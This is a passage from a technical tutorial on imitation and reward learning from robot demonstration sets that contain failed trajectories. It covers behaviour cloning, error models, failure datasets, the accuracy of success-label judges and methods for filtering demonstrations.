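# Imitation and reward learning from demonstration sets that contain failed trajectories

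## Demonstrations, failures and what learning methods assume about them

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task by example. A person performs the task, a computer records it, and a learning algorithm fits a controller to the recordings. Engineers use these methods when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give the examples of driving and knot-tying, which an expert can demonstrate even though it is hard to write down what counts as doing them well.

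Imitation and reward learning methods often assume that demonstrations are optimal, or at least good. However, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, describe failures as unavoidable when people collect data by hand, because of operator mistakes and environmental factors. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), most robot datasets are still heavily weighted towards successes, and their makers frequently discard failed attempts or label them only coarsely.

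### A person, a robot arm and a can

The running example is a task from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). A simulated robot arm has to move a drink can from a large bin to a smaller one. Six people, some of them thousands of miles from the simulation server, steered the arm with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a browser. An operator working this way sometimes closes the gripper without grasping the can, or lets go of it halfway.

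The state, s, is the arrangement of the arm, the gripper and the can at a given time step. The action, a, is the operator's command, such as to move in a given direction or to open or close the gripper. The simulator then produces the next state. The learner has to produce a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt. On this task, an experienced operator's demonstration takes about 116 steps, while the two least experienced of the six operators needed about 304.

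A reward function assigns a number to each step. Here it can be 1 when the can is in the target bin and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is the expected total reward from following a policy from that state on, usually with later rewards discounted a little. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected total from first taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A mistake can lower the action-value without changing the immediate reward. Opening the gripper in mid-air and carrying the can onwards both earn a reward of 0 at that step, but opening the gripper has a lower action-value because it no longer leads to a can in the bin.

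A failed trajectory is a demonstration that ends in an outcome the demonstrator did not intend, such as a dropped can. A slip is a single unintended action, such as a misclick. The intended behaviour is what the demonstrator was trying to do, as opposed to what the computer recorded. The contamination rate, ε, is the share of the demonstration set that is faulty, and its value depends on whether that share is measured in trajectories or steps. Suppose 20 of 200 attempts end with a dropped can, and only five steps in each of those 20 were at fault. If every attempt has 116 steps, ε is 10% of trajectories but about 0.4% of steps.

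### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use such recordings. It treats imitation as supervised learning, with the state as input and the demonstrated action as the correct answer. Given N recorded steps, the learner adjusts the parameters θ of its policy to minimise the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

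Mandlekar and colleagues write the loss as the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood for a policy with Gaussian noise of fixed size. In either form, every step carries equal weight and no term depends on the outcome. The cloned policy is therefore trained to imitate an accidental opening of the gripper just like any other action, and it learns to drop cans some of the time. Cloning has a weakness even on clean data, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute to covariate shift. Small errors carry the policy into states that no demonstrator visited, where it makes more errors, and these compound.

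An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm takes the same recordings and returns a reward function that would explain them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward, then turns that function into a policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The answer is never unique, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so each IRL method needs a further principle for choosing among the candidates. Because a reward describes the goal rather than the motions, it can still apply when someone moves the bin. IRL also evaluates whole trajectories, which avoids the compounding errors of cloning, but many versions have to run reinforcement learning repeatedly in an inner loop. When the recordings include failures, the assumption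 of optimal behaviour, taken literally, requires the algorithm to find a reward under which dropping the can was the right thing to do.

Generative adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon introduced, skips the explicit reward and matches behaviour directly. The policy first acts in the environment and produces state-action pairs of its own. A classifier, the discriminator D(s, a), then learns to estimate the probability that a given pair came from the policy and not from the demonstrations. Next, a reinforcement learning step changes the policy so as to lower log D, that is, to produce pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. The cycle repeats until the discriminator can no longer separate the two. In symbols, the policy minimises and the discriminator maximises

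E_policy[log D(s, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where H(π) is an entropy term that keeps the policy from becoming deterministic too early and λ sets its strength. The discriminator thus works as a surrogate reward, as *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) puts it. Ho and Ermon derived the scheme from IRL: they proved that IRL without any regularisation, followed by reinforcement learning, yields a policy that visits each state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. For a contaminated set this is an awkward guarantee, because the second expectation averages over all demonstrated pairs alike and a perfect match reproduces the drops at their recorded frequency. Weighting methods intervene in that average.

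### Two models of human error

Most IRL methods in use today relax the demand for optimality by assuming that people choose well on the whole, with some noise. The usual form of the noise is the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum over all available actions a′

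The constant β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choices are uniformly random, and as β grows they approach optimal. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this model the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) also state it for entire demonstrations, replacing Q with the trajectory's total reward. They show how a learner inverts the model using Bayes' rule. The probability of a reward function given a demonstration is proportional to the probability of the demonstration given that reward function, times the prior.

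The model carries a strong assumption about mistakes. Divide the probabilities of two actions, and the sum cancels:

P(a | s) / P(b | s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)])

Under this model, the ratio above depends exponentially on the gap in value and on nothing else, so small inefficiencies are common and mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more value. The standard justifications for the model leave open whether people err this way, because they do not draw on observations of operators' mistakes. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for someone whose choices fall, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives it from axioms, chiefly that the ratio should depend only on the value gap, and offers those axioms as a rule for designing agents, not as a description of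 human choice.

A thumb that slips on a smartphone screen does not weigh consequences. The lapse model allows for this by mixing in a second source of actions:

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) · Boltzmann(a | s) + ε / |A|

Here |A| is the number of available actions and ε is the lapse rate, the probability that the person acts without regard to the values. We also use ε for the contamination rate because a lapse rate is in effect a contamination rate counted in steps. Even a low lapse rate can affect most demonstrations. If lapses occur independently at 1% of steps, about 69% of 116-step demonstrations contain at least one.

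In this example, an operator carrying the can has three options. The values below are invented for illustration, with β = 20 and a lapse rate of 3%.

| Action while carrying the can | Q | Boltzmann model | Lapse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on towards the bin | 1.0 | 88% | 86% |
| Swing a little wide | 0.9 | 12% | 13% |
| Open the gripper | 0.0 | 1 in 550 million | 1 in 100 |

The lapse term adds the same one percentage point to the probability of every action, so lapses produce serious slips as often as minor ones. The two models give nearly the same probabilities for everyday sloppiness, but their probabilities for dropping the can differ by a factor of more than five million. Under the Boltzmann model a drop is almost impossible, so a learner that uses this model may account for a drop in the data by inferring a smaller penalty for drops.

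Reward learning from human judgements adopted the lapse term early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two video clips showed better behaviour, and assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered uniformly at random. They reasoned that raters have a constant probability of error, however much better one clip is than the other, but did not explain why they chose 10%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) replaced the 10% with a constant fitted to the data. Both papers concern comparisons rather than demonstrations, but the argument applies readily to someone operating a gripper.

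The lapse model, which psychologists have used for years to fit choice data, is itself a simplification. In *Dynamic noise estimation*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) object to its fixed lapse rate because attention tends to wander for a stretch of trials and then return. When they simulated such stretches, a model with constant ε overestimated noise during the attentive periods and underestimated it during the inattentive ones. Their alternative, in which the subject switches between an engaged and a random state, fitted significantly better in two of four datasets from people and animals, so constant ε is often a tolerable approximation. The assumption that lapses are uniformly distributed is also doubtful, because a hand that misses its target usually misses by a little. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* accordingly allows lapses to follow a biased distribution.

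Some errors fit neither model. *SLIM* (2025), a study of a legged robot with an arm, lists how human operators failed to pick up a cube. Some stopped too far away, or misjudged the distance because they saw the scene through a single camera. An operator who misjudges distance may well err in the same direction each time, while taking the best action for the scene as it appears to them. Averaging over more demonstrations does not remove such an error.

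### Failed outcomes and wrong actions

The dropped can, used so far as an example of a mistake, is strictly an outcome of the whole trajectory. A wrong action occurs at a single step and is naturally defined as one whose value Q(s, a) is well below that of the best action available in that state. A trajectory can fail without containing a wrong action, or succeed despite containing one.

A failed trajectory may consist mostly of good steps. Mandlekar and colleagues built a diagnostic dataset in which one experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the can goes into the correct bin, and in the other, the operator deliberately tosses it out of the arm's workspace. The two are similar up to the grasp, so labeling the entire second recording "bad" also labels a sound approach and grasp as bad. Accidental failures are harder to separate into good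 and bad steps, since the fault can occur well before the visible event. In *SLIM*, the operator grasped a cube incompletely, and it slid out later while the robot was moving. The steps in between are hard to classify because carrying on is right if the grip is firm and wrong if it is loose, and the recorded state may not show which. Other failures involve no wrong action and are caused by the environment.

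Successful trajectories can also contain mistakes. *$R^3$* (2026), a study of robots that reason in natural language, includes expert-collected examples from a block-arranging task. In one, the robot is told to move the red moon but moves the blue moon, and the expert corrects this at the next step. In another, the robot accidentally pushes the wrong block, which completes the task. Filtering by outcome would keep both recordings, including the wrong moves.

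*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) measured how often AI agents controlling robots recover from failed actions. Across 12 benchmarks, 1,989 episodes contained at least one failed action, and in 76.2% of them the agent had repaired or worked around the first failure by the end of the episode. Human operators may do better or worse, but if their rate is similar, they correct most first failures.

Demonstrations that contain corrected mistakes are worth keeping. *EgoRecovery* (2026) tested robot policies from starting positions in which something had already gone wrong. Policies trained only on smooth, successful demonstrations never recovered. Adding 50 recordings of recoveries on the robot to 50 successful demonstrations raised the average recovery rate to 52.5%. Those recoveries were collected deliberately, but a corrected slip in an ordinary demonstration also shows how to recover, and deleting every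 trajectory with a slip removes that information. Only the slip itself is suspect, and the steps after it may be the most useful in the set. A plain success-or-failure label cannot distinguish the slip from the recovery. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* asks dataset makers to record when a failure began, what caused it and how the operator recovered. Few existing sets include such notes.

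A practitioner with a contaminated set can respond in four ways:

- Remove: filter out the suspect demonstrations or steps before training.
- Down-weight: keep everything, but multiply each demonstration or step in the loss by a confidence score, an estimated probability that it came from intended behaviour.
- Resist: choose an outlier-robust loss or model of human error, one whose result changes little when a small share of the data is arbitrarily wrong, so that nobody has to say which share.
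- Learn from: label the failures as failures and use them as evidence of what to avoid.

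## Sorting the failures and estimating the damage they do

To choose among the four responses, a practitioner needs to know what kinds of failure the demonstration set contains, where in the trajectory they begin, whether outcome labels exist, and what share of the trajectories and of the steps is faulty.

### Kinds of failure

| Kind | Example from the can task | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
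| Isolated slip | A thumb brushes the gripper control once | One odd action, often corrected straight away |
| Systematic operator error | An operator misjudges depth on the video stream and keeps closing the gripper short of the can | The same error in many of one person's demonstrations |
| Crash or other failed outcome | The arm hits the bin, or the can lands outside it | The final state, or a sudden stop |
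| Recording fault | The camera image freezes or lags behind the logged commands | Images and commands that do not match |

These categories overlap. Slips and systematic errors are causes, and either can result in a crash. A recording fault can ruin a demonstration even when the operator did everything right.

*RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a dataset of demonstrations on two-armed robots, lists fatigue, momentary distraction, inconsistent habits and outside disturbances as threats to data quality. Its inspectors check trajectories against twelve criteria, which cover unintended contact, irregular motion, sensor artefacts and failure at the task. Fatigue and distraction should mostly cause scattered slips, whereas a bad habit produces the same error repeatedly. According to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), novices move more slowly than experts, make more errors and give less stable demonstrations.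 Breaking the failure count down by operator is therefore worthwhile, because a systematic error is likely if one person accounts for most of the failures.

Recording faults are easy to miss because the demonstration looks fine. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses one that arises when recording people using desktop computers. If the software pairs each click with the screenshot from that moment, the mouse pointer is already over the correct button, and a model trained on these pairs could learn to click wherever the pointer is. Wang and colleagues instead paired each click with the last visually distinct frame from before the mouse began to move. Uncorrected, the fault would affect nearly every click in the set, even if the operators made no mistakes.

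### Where a failure begins

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines two terms that carry over from computer use to robotics. The root-cause step is the earliest action that is never undone and without which the task could still have been solved. The error horizon is the number of steps between the root cause and the first visible sign of trouble. If an operator grips an object badly and later drops it, the root cause is the grasp and the error horizon is the number of steps spent carrying the object. A slip that the operator corrects is not a root cause.

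The horizon, meaning the number of steps before an error surfaces, determines how much of a failed trajectory is suspect. Hu and colleagues labelled 100 human demonstrations from AgentNet, the dataset collected for *OpenCUA*. Execution errors such as misclicks, typos and wrong menus made up 84.3% of the root causes, and errors surfaced within one step. In 619 failed attempts by six AI agents, 57.3% of root causes were errors of planning or perception, and the median error surfaced 17 steps later. Hu and colleagues attribute the types of error in AgentNet to human demonstrators knowing the goal. They attribute its short horizon to the automatic checker used to find errors, which compared only the screenshots immediately before and after each action. The checker could not detect errors that surfaced later, so human errors may not always be visible at once.

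People also find it harder to say when a failure happened than whether it happened. For *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators independently marked failures in 914 clips from robot world models, which generate video of a robot at work. Their agreement on whether a clip contained a failure was 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lower for longer clips, falling from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. When both annotators marked the same physically implausible event, their time spans overlapped for only 53% of the total time they covered. Generated video may be harder to judge than a real recording, but a practitioner should still treat a marked onset as approximate and leave a margin before it.

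### Datasets that keep their failures

Mandlekar and colleagues' paired can demonstrations are part of robomimic, their public collection of datasets and code. The operator threw the can away on purpose in half of them, so the labels are certain but the failures are much more uniform than accidents would be.

Robomimic also contains 300 demonstrations of the can task by the six operators, two of whom are classed as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". Plain behaviour cloning succeeded 83% of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations from the better pair, and 57% when trained on 100 from the worse pair. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's, plain cloning's success rate fell to 76%. On a harder task, fitting a square nut over a rod, the same addition raised the success rate of a cloned policy with a memory of earlier steps from 66%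 to 73%, so clumsy demonstrations can be useful, depending on the learner.

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger set with accidental failures. Fifty people at 13 institutions operated identical robot arms with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset and marked after each attempt whether it had succeeded. About 76,000 attempts did and roughly 16,000 did not, a contamination rate of about 17% of trajectories. The public release includes the failures, though the paper's stated dataset size excludes them. The success mark covers only the outcome, so finding where an attempt went wrong requires watching it. The release also identifies the operator of each trajectory, which makes it possible to look for systematic errors.

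Episodes marked successful in DROID can still contain steps that aren't useful. Before training *MolmoAct2* (2026), a family of robot control models, its developers took the successful episodes, cut out idle stretches and rewrote the language instructions, keeping 74,604 episodes.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) draws on two other robot datasets, RH20T and REASSEMBLE, to test automatic failure detectors. In RH20T, the operator rates each attempt from 0 to 9, where 0 means that the robot malfunctioned, 1 means that it finished the motion but missed the goal, and anything higher is a success. This separates hardware trouble from a missed goal, which a plain success mark does not. REASSEMBLE shows how much the unit of counting matters. It consists of 153 long recordings of assembly work, cut into about 4,551 short actions, of which 516 failed. That is 11% of actions,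 but more than three failures per recording on average. If the failures are spread fairly evenly, most recordings contain at least one, and discarding every recording with a failure would remove most of the data.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, provide the most detailed labels. Their annotators marked the frame at which failure was imminent, the part of the task in which it began, and its type. The types are a wrong plan, a wrong gripper position or angle, a gripper that did not open or close properly, and outside interference. Human operators produced 4,995 of the 5,202 trajectories. The failure share of 87% is presumably high because the dataset is meant to train models to diagnose failures, so it is a poor guide to how often operators fail.

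| Dataset | Unit | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic, paired set | Demonstration | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| DROID | Trajectory | About 16,000 of 92,000 | 17% |
| RH20T, as used in *FailBench* | Trajectory | 838 of 12,625 | 7% |
| REASSEMBLE | Short action | 516 of 4,551 | 11% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Trajectory | 4,545 of 5,202 | 87% |

AgentNet contains 22,625 human demonstrations of computer use, averaging 18.6 steps each. Wang and colleagues did not require every action to be correct, because they wanted models to learn to notice and repair errors. They had a language model examine each step and did not train on those it flagged as incorrect or redundant. People also graded every task, but on goal clarity, diversity and complexity, so a good grade does not mean the demonstration succeeded.

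*TEC* (2026) collects explanations of failures from the demonstrators themselves. It contains 5,370 attempts to answer 58 questions by searching the web. Software checks each answer against the known one. A participant who answered incorrectly watches a replay of the session, writes down what went wrong and how to fix it, and then tries again. These records are unusually direct evidence of intended behaviour, although people's explanations of their own mistakes can be wrong.

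Many demonstration sets no longer contain their failures, so nobody can use them to estimate the original error rate. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), annotators could discard an attempt they disliked or rewrite the task description to match what they had actually done. Rule-based filters then removed more faulty trajectories and steps, leaving 312 trajectories.

A trajectory label is also easy to mistake for a step label. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) describes a dataset in which every time step inherits its episode's label. This suits the paper's purpose of learning how promising each state is, but a per-step contamination rate cannot be calculated from such labels.

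### How far to trust success labels

Researchers who inject known defects into a clean set know the contamination rate exactly. Everyone else relies on labels, which increasingly come from vision-language models (models that take images and text as input).

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. Models did well when the outcome was visible in the movement of an object and poorly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. None scored above 0.60 on REASSEMBLE's assembly actions. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of the stronger models and found that it tended to label ambiguous cases as successes.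 They did not test the largest current models, which may do better.

Published accuracy figures for specialised detectors can be misleading. RoboFAC-7B, for example, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in the test set were failures. On a balanced sample, Navasardyan and colleagues found that it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. All five specialised detectors did worse overall than the general models they were built from.

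The detector in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) did better on the model of robot it was trained on, reaching 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes. On those episodes, it scored a random success above a random failure 99.3% of the time. On 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the figure was 89.0%, slightly below the 90.0% of the general model it was built on. The extra training therefore helped mainly on robots like those in the training data.

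Detectors also differ in which kind of error they make more often. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a test in which a vision-language model judged 100 real robot clips, half of them successes. It recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. If a judge with these error rates labelled 1,000 demonstrations, of which 100 had failed, it would flag 90 of the failures and 306 of the 900 successes. The set would appear to be 40% contaminated when the true rate is 10%. Discarding everything flagged would reduce contamination to 1.7% but would also remove a third of the good data.

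The true rate can be recovered if the judge's error rates are known. Let f be the share of demonstrations flagged, h the share of failures that the judge flags, and q the share of successes that it flags by mistake. Then f = εh + (1 − ε)q, and therefore

ε = (f − q) / (h − q)

In the example, this gives (0.396 − 0.34) / (0.90 − 0.34) = 0.10. The values of h and q have to come from a hand-labelled sample of the same dataset because error rates vary so much between sources.

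Judges of computer use have similar problems. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared language-model judges with expert annotators on web tasks and found that none exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the trajectories each judge passed had failed. Precision depends on the mix of successes and failures, and the same judge would have higher precision on human demonstrations, most of which succeed. Hand-written rules recognised only 55.9% of the real successes, partly because they required exact wording. *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) breaks down the rules' performance by benchmark. On WorkArena, they recognised 92% of the successes and passed no failures, but on AssistantBench only a quarter of the trajectories they passed had succeeded. The automatic judge in *GUI-360°* (2025) agreed with human annotators on 86 of 100 trajectories.

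Labelling a small random sample by hand is therefore worthwhile even when the demonstrations already have labels, but it gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Ten failures in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18%.

### What behaviour cloning learns from a mixed set

The overall contamination rate is a poor guide to the damage because a policy acts in one state at a time. Suppose that the policy can set its action probabilities freely in each state. Let n(s, a) be the number of times the demonstrators took action a in state s, and n(s) the total number of recorded visits to s. Apart from a constant factor, the part of the cloning loss that concerns s is

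−Σₐ n(s, a) log π(a | s)

Minimising this while keeping the probabilities summing to 1 makes each probability proportional to its count, so π(a | s) = n(s, a) / n(s). The clone reproduces the recorded frequencies. Now split the visits into those from successful trajectories, n_S(s), and those from failed ones, n_F(s). The same result becomes

π(a | s) = [1 − c(s)] π_S(a | s) + c(s) π_F(a | s), where c(s) = n_F(s) / [n_S(s) + n_F(s)]

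Here π_S and π_F are the action frequencies in the two groups. The weight c(s) is the local contamination, the share of visits to this state that come from failed trajectories. Its relation to the trajectory contamination rate ε is simplest in terms of odds:

c(s) / [1 − c(s)] = ε / (1 − ε) × v_F(s) / v_S(s)

where v_F(s) and v_S(s) are the average numbers of visits per failed and per successful trajectory. If failures visit a state far more often than successes do, local contamination far exceeds ε.

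A set of 100 demonstrations of the can task might contain 10 failures, all of which pass once through a state near the bin's edge and open the gripper too early there. Only 2 of the 90 successes pass through that state, and both continue without opening the gripper. The overall odds of failure to success are 1 to 9, but the average failure visits this state 45 times as often as the average success, so the odds there are 5 to 1. In that state, the clone opens the gripper 10 times in 12, or 83% of the time, although only 10% of the trajectories failed.

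The same 10 failures may do no harm elsewhere, because the damage is concentrated around the root causes. At the starting position, for example, local contamination is 10%, but if the failed attempts began well, they contain no mistakes there to copy.

The clone's overall failure rate depends on how often it reaches the edge. If it goes there as often as the demonstrators did, in 12% of attempts, it drops the can in 12% × 83% = 10% of attempts, which matches the demonstrators' failure rate. But cloned policies drift, and if small errors bring the clone to the edge in 30% of attempts, it fails in 25%. A policy that always takes the most frequent action would drop the can every time it reached the edge. If only 5 of the 12 visits had been failures, this policy would never have dropped the can there.

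With the squared-error loss, the clone outputs the average of the recorded actions. If the 10 failures steer 6 cm to the left and the 2 successes steer 6 cm to the right, the clone steers 4 cm to the left, a movement that nobody demonstrated.

The paired robomimic set gives a rough check on this reasoning. A policy that copied its even mixture of placements and tosses exactly would succeed 50% of the time. Mandlekar and colleagues measured 64% for plain cloning and 70% for the version with memory. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run. The version with memory was nearly perfect when trained on 100 good demonstrations, so the failures lowered its success rate by about 30 percentage points, even though they are easy to describe.

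Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, and training data from nearby states also affects a neural network's output at a given state. The practical way to estimate c(s) is to divide the task into phases or regions, such as approach, grasp, carrying and release, and count the visits from failed and successful trajectories in each.

### Noise that averages out and errors that do not

More data reduces the error from some faults, such as random shaking in an operator's hand. If each recorded movement is the intended one plus independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of n recordings has a typical error of σ/√n. When σ is 10 mm, the error is 5 mm after 4 recordings and 0.5 mm after 400.

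A repeated error, by contrast, shifts the average away from the intended movement by c × b, where c is the share of recordings with the error and b is its size. When 30% of the recordings go 10 mm too far to the left, the clone ends up 3 mm too far to the left, and thousands more recordings of the same kind make this error more consistent without reducing it. Recordings from other people help if those people do not share the error, but they may well share it if the cause is a badly placed camera that everyone has to use.

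Accidental gripper openings do not average out in this way either, because there is no opposite mistake to cancel them. If the gripper opens by accident in 1% of steps, more data only makes the clone's estimate of that 1% more accurate. A policy that samples actions at these frequencies would open the gripper at least once in 39% of 50-step carries. Always choosing the most frequent action can fix this, provided that accidental openings remain a minority in every state that matters.

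### Checklist before choosing a method

1. Play back some recordings and confirm that images and commands match.
2. Label about 100 randomly chosen demonstrations by hand and sort the failures by kind.
3. For each failure, note the root-cause step and the step at which the error becomes visible.
4. Work out the contamination rate by trajectory and by step, then break it down by operator.
5. Find out who or what produced any existing outcome labels, and measure their error rates on the hand-labelled sample.
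6. Estimate local contamination in each phase of the task, especially around the root causes.
7. Check whether the wrong actions there resemble one another. If they do, collecting more of the same data will not help.

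## Scoring demonstrations and removing the failed ones

Filtering involves scoring each demonstration, discarding those below a cut-off, and training a new policy on the rest. The cut-off can be a threshold, which keeps every demonstration with a high enough score, or a budget, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. The methods differ mainly in how they produce the score.

### When the success labels are reliable

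If every demonstration has a trustworthy success label, the label can serve as the score, and the filter keeps only the successes. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) compared policies trained on three contaminated sets with policies trained after every demonstration known to be bad was removed.

| Task | Success rate, all demonstrations | Success rate, bad ones removed |
|---|---|---|
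| 1 | 10.7% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 90.7% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 97.3% |

Each figure is an average over five training runs, with 30 attempts per run. The gain on task 2 is the least certain because its success rate before filtering had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points between runs. The oracle-clean baseline, a policy trained only on demonstrations known to be good, is the usual upper reference for other filters.

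Simulators can supply such labels because they record the true outcome of every attempt. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), five rounds of selecting training data by the simulator's record gave a success rate of 97.0%, against 66.8% in the comparison condition.

*Imitating What Works* (2026) uses a simulator to label data from videos of people handling objects. The system combines each recorded object motion with a possible robot grasp, simulates the result, and drops the combinations that fail. Some fail because the software tracked the object badly, and mixing those trajectories back into the training set strongly degraded the policy's predictions. Others fail because of the robot's shape, such as when a grasp from the wrong side later drives its wrist into the table. The person in the video may have done the task well, so a success label based on the video would be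 wrong for the robot.

Even a perfectly reliable success label covers only the outcome. *FailPatch* (2026) used an automatic annotator to review 200 successful attempts by robot policies on four simulated tasks. The annotator excluded 22 of them (11%) for errors along the way, such as picking up the wrong object and switching back, a visible collision, or a failed placement followed by a retry.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

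Most filters discard some good demonstrations and keep some failed ones. If 80 of 200 demonstrations failed, a filter that keeps 90% of the good ones and 10% of the failed ones leaves 108 good and 8 failed demonstrations. The contamination rate falls from 40% of trajectories to 6.9% (8 of 116).

The general rule is again simplest in odds. Let h be the share of failures that the filter removes and q the share of successes that it removes by mistake. The contamination rate after filtering, ε′, satisfies

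ε′ / (1 − ε′) = ε / (1 − ε) × (1 − h) / (1 − q)

In the example, the last factor is 0.1/0.9, so the filter divides the odds of failure by nine. It does so whatever the initial contamination rate, but the price in good demonstrations varies:

| Failed before filtering | Failed discarded | Good discarded | Contamination after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 200 (40%) | 72 | 12 | 6.9% |
| 20 of 200 (10%) | 18 | 18 | 1.2% |
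| 10 of 200 (5%) | 9 | 19 | 0.6% |

This filter throws away more good demonstrations than failed ones when the contamination rate is below 10%. That may still be worthwhile if good demonstrations are plentiful and failures are dangerous to copy.

The rule also applies to local contamination if the filter is as accurate on demonstrations that pass through the state as it is overall. In the earlier example of the can near the bin's edge, the odds of failure to success were 5 to 1, and the expected odds after filtering are 5 to 9. Local contamination is then still 36%, although overall contamination is only 1.2%. A policy that always takes the most frequent action would now continue to the bin, but one that samples from the recorded frequencies would still drop the can on about a third of its visits to that state.

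Running the same filter again does not divide the odds by nine a second time, because the remaining failures are ones it has already accepted and will probably accept again. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* reports a related effect. Selecting by true outcome made one type of failure, "hovers" at a tray, much rarer, but an automatic judge accepted 50.0% of the hovers that remained, compared with 31.1% in the comparison condition. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the tray's rim and 148 of 160 below it.

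### Comparing gradients with a few trusted demonstrations

Labelling every demonstration by hand takes time, but checking 10 or 20 is usually feasible. Influence functions offer a way to extend that small amount of trusted data to the whole set. They estimate how a model's performance would change if one training example counted for slightly more, without retraining the model. *TUCO* (2026), a method for selecting simulated demonstrations to train real robots, uses the standard form. If the weight of training example z rises by a small amount w, a performance measure f changes at the rate

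df/dw = −∇f(θ)ᵀ M⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each of the policy's parameters θ. Similarly, ∇f is the gradient of the performance measure, and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. For a large neural network, M is too big to invert directly, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, leave it out. Their method starts from a policy cloned from the entire contaminated set and a small validation set, V, of demonstrations known to be good. For every recorded step in either set, it computes

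g(s, a) = ∇ log π(a | s) / ‖∇ log π(a | s)‖

This is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the recorded action more probable, scaled to length 1. Each training step then receives the score

score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′)ᵀ g(s, a), with the maximum over all steps (s′, a′) in V

The product of two vectors of length 1 lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely their directions agree. To see why agreement matters, move the parameters a small distance η along g(s, a), as training on that step would do. The log-probability of a trusted action a′ in state s′ then changes by approximately

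η ∇ log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ g(s, a)

If this score is positive, learning the training step also makes the trusted action more likely. Two recordings of the gripper closing properly on the can should push the network in similar directions, so their score should be high.

Influence methods usually sum or average the agreement over the whole validation set. Lee and colleagues take the maximum because most validation steps are unrelated to the training step being scored. If a grasping step has a similarity of 0.8 with one trusted grasp and 0 with 99 trusted steps of reaching and carrying, its average similarity is 0.008, but its maximum is 0.8. However, the maximum ignores disagreement. A wrong action can point in the opposite direction to the trusted action for the same state and still receive a positive score because it faintly resembles some other trusted step.

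The final score of a demonstration is the mean over its steps:

score(τ) = (1 / |τ|) Σ score(s, a)

The filter keeps the N demonstrations with the highest mean step scores. This works best when a failure affects a long stretch of the recording. In a 116-step demonstration where 111 sound steps score 0.6 and five faulty ones score 0.1, the mean is 0.58, barely below the 0.6 of a clean recording.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless had good reason to select whole trajectories. In preliminary experiments, selecting individual steps kept many similar grasping moments but dropped reaching motions and some alternative ways of doing the task. In an ablation, which tests a method's components one at a time, selecting individual steps also gave a lower policy success rate than selecting trajectories. Replacing the maximum with an average lowered both the success rate and the share of good data selected.

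### Tests on cans, bananas and pens

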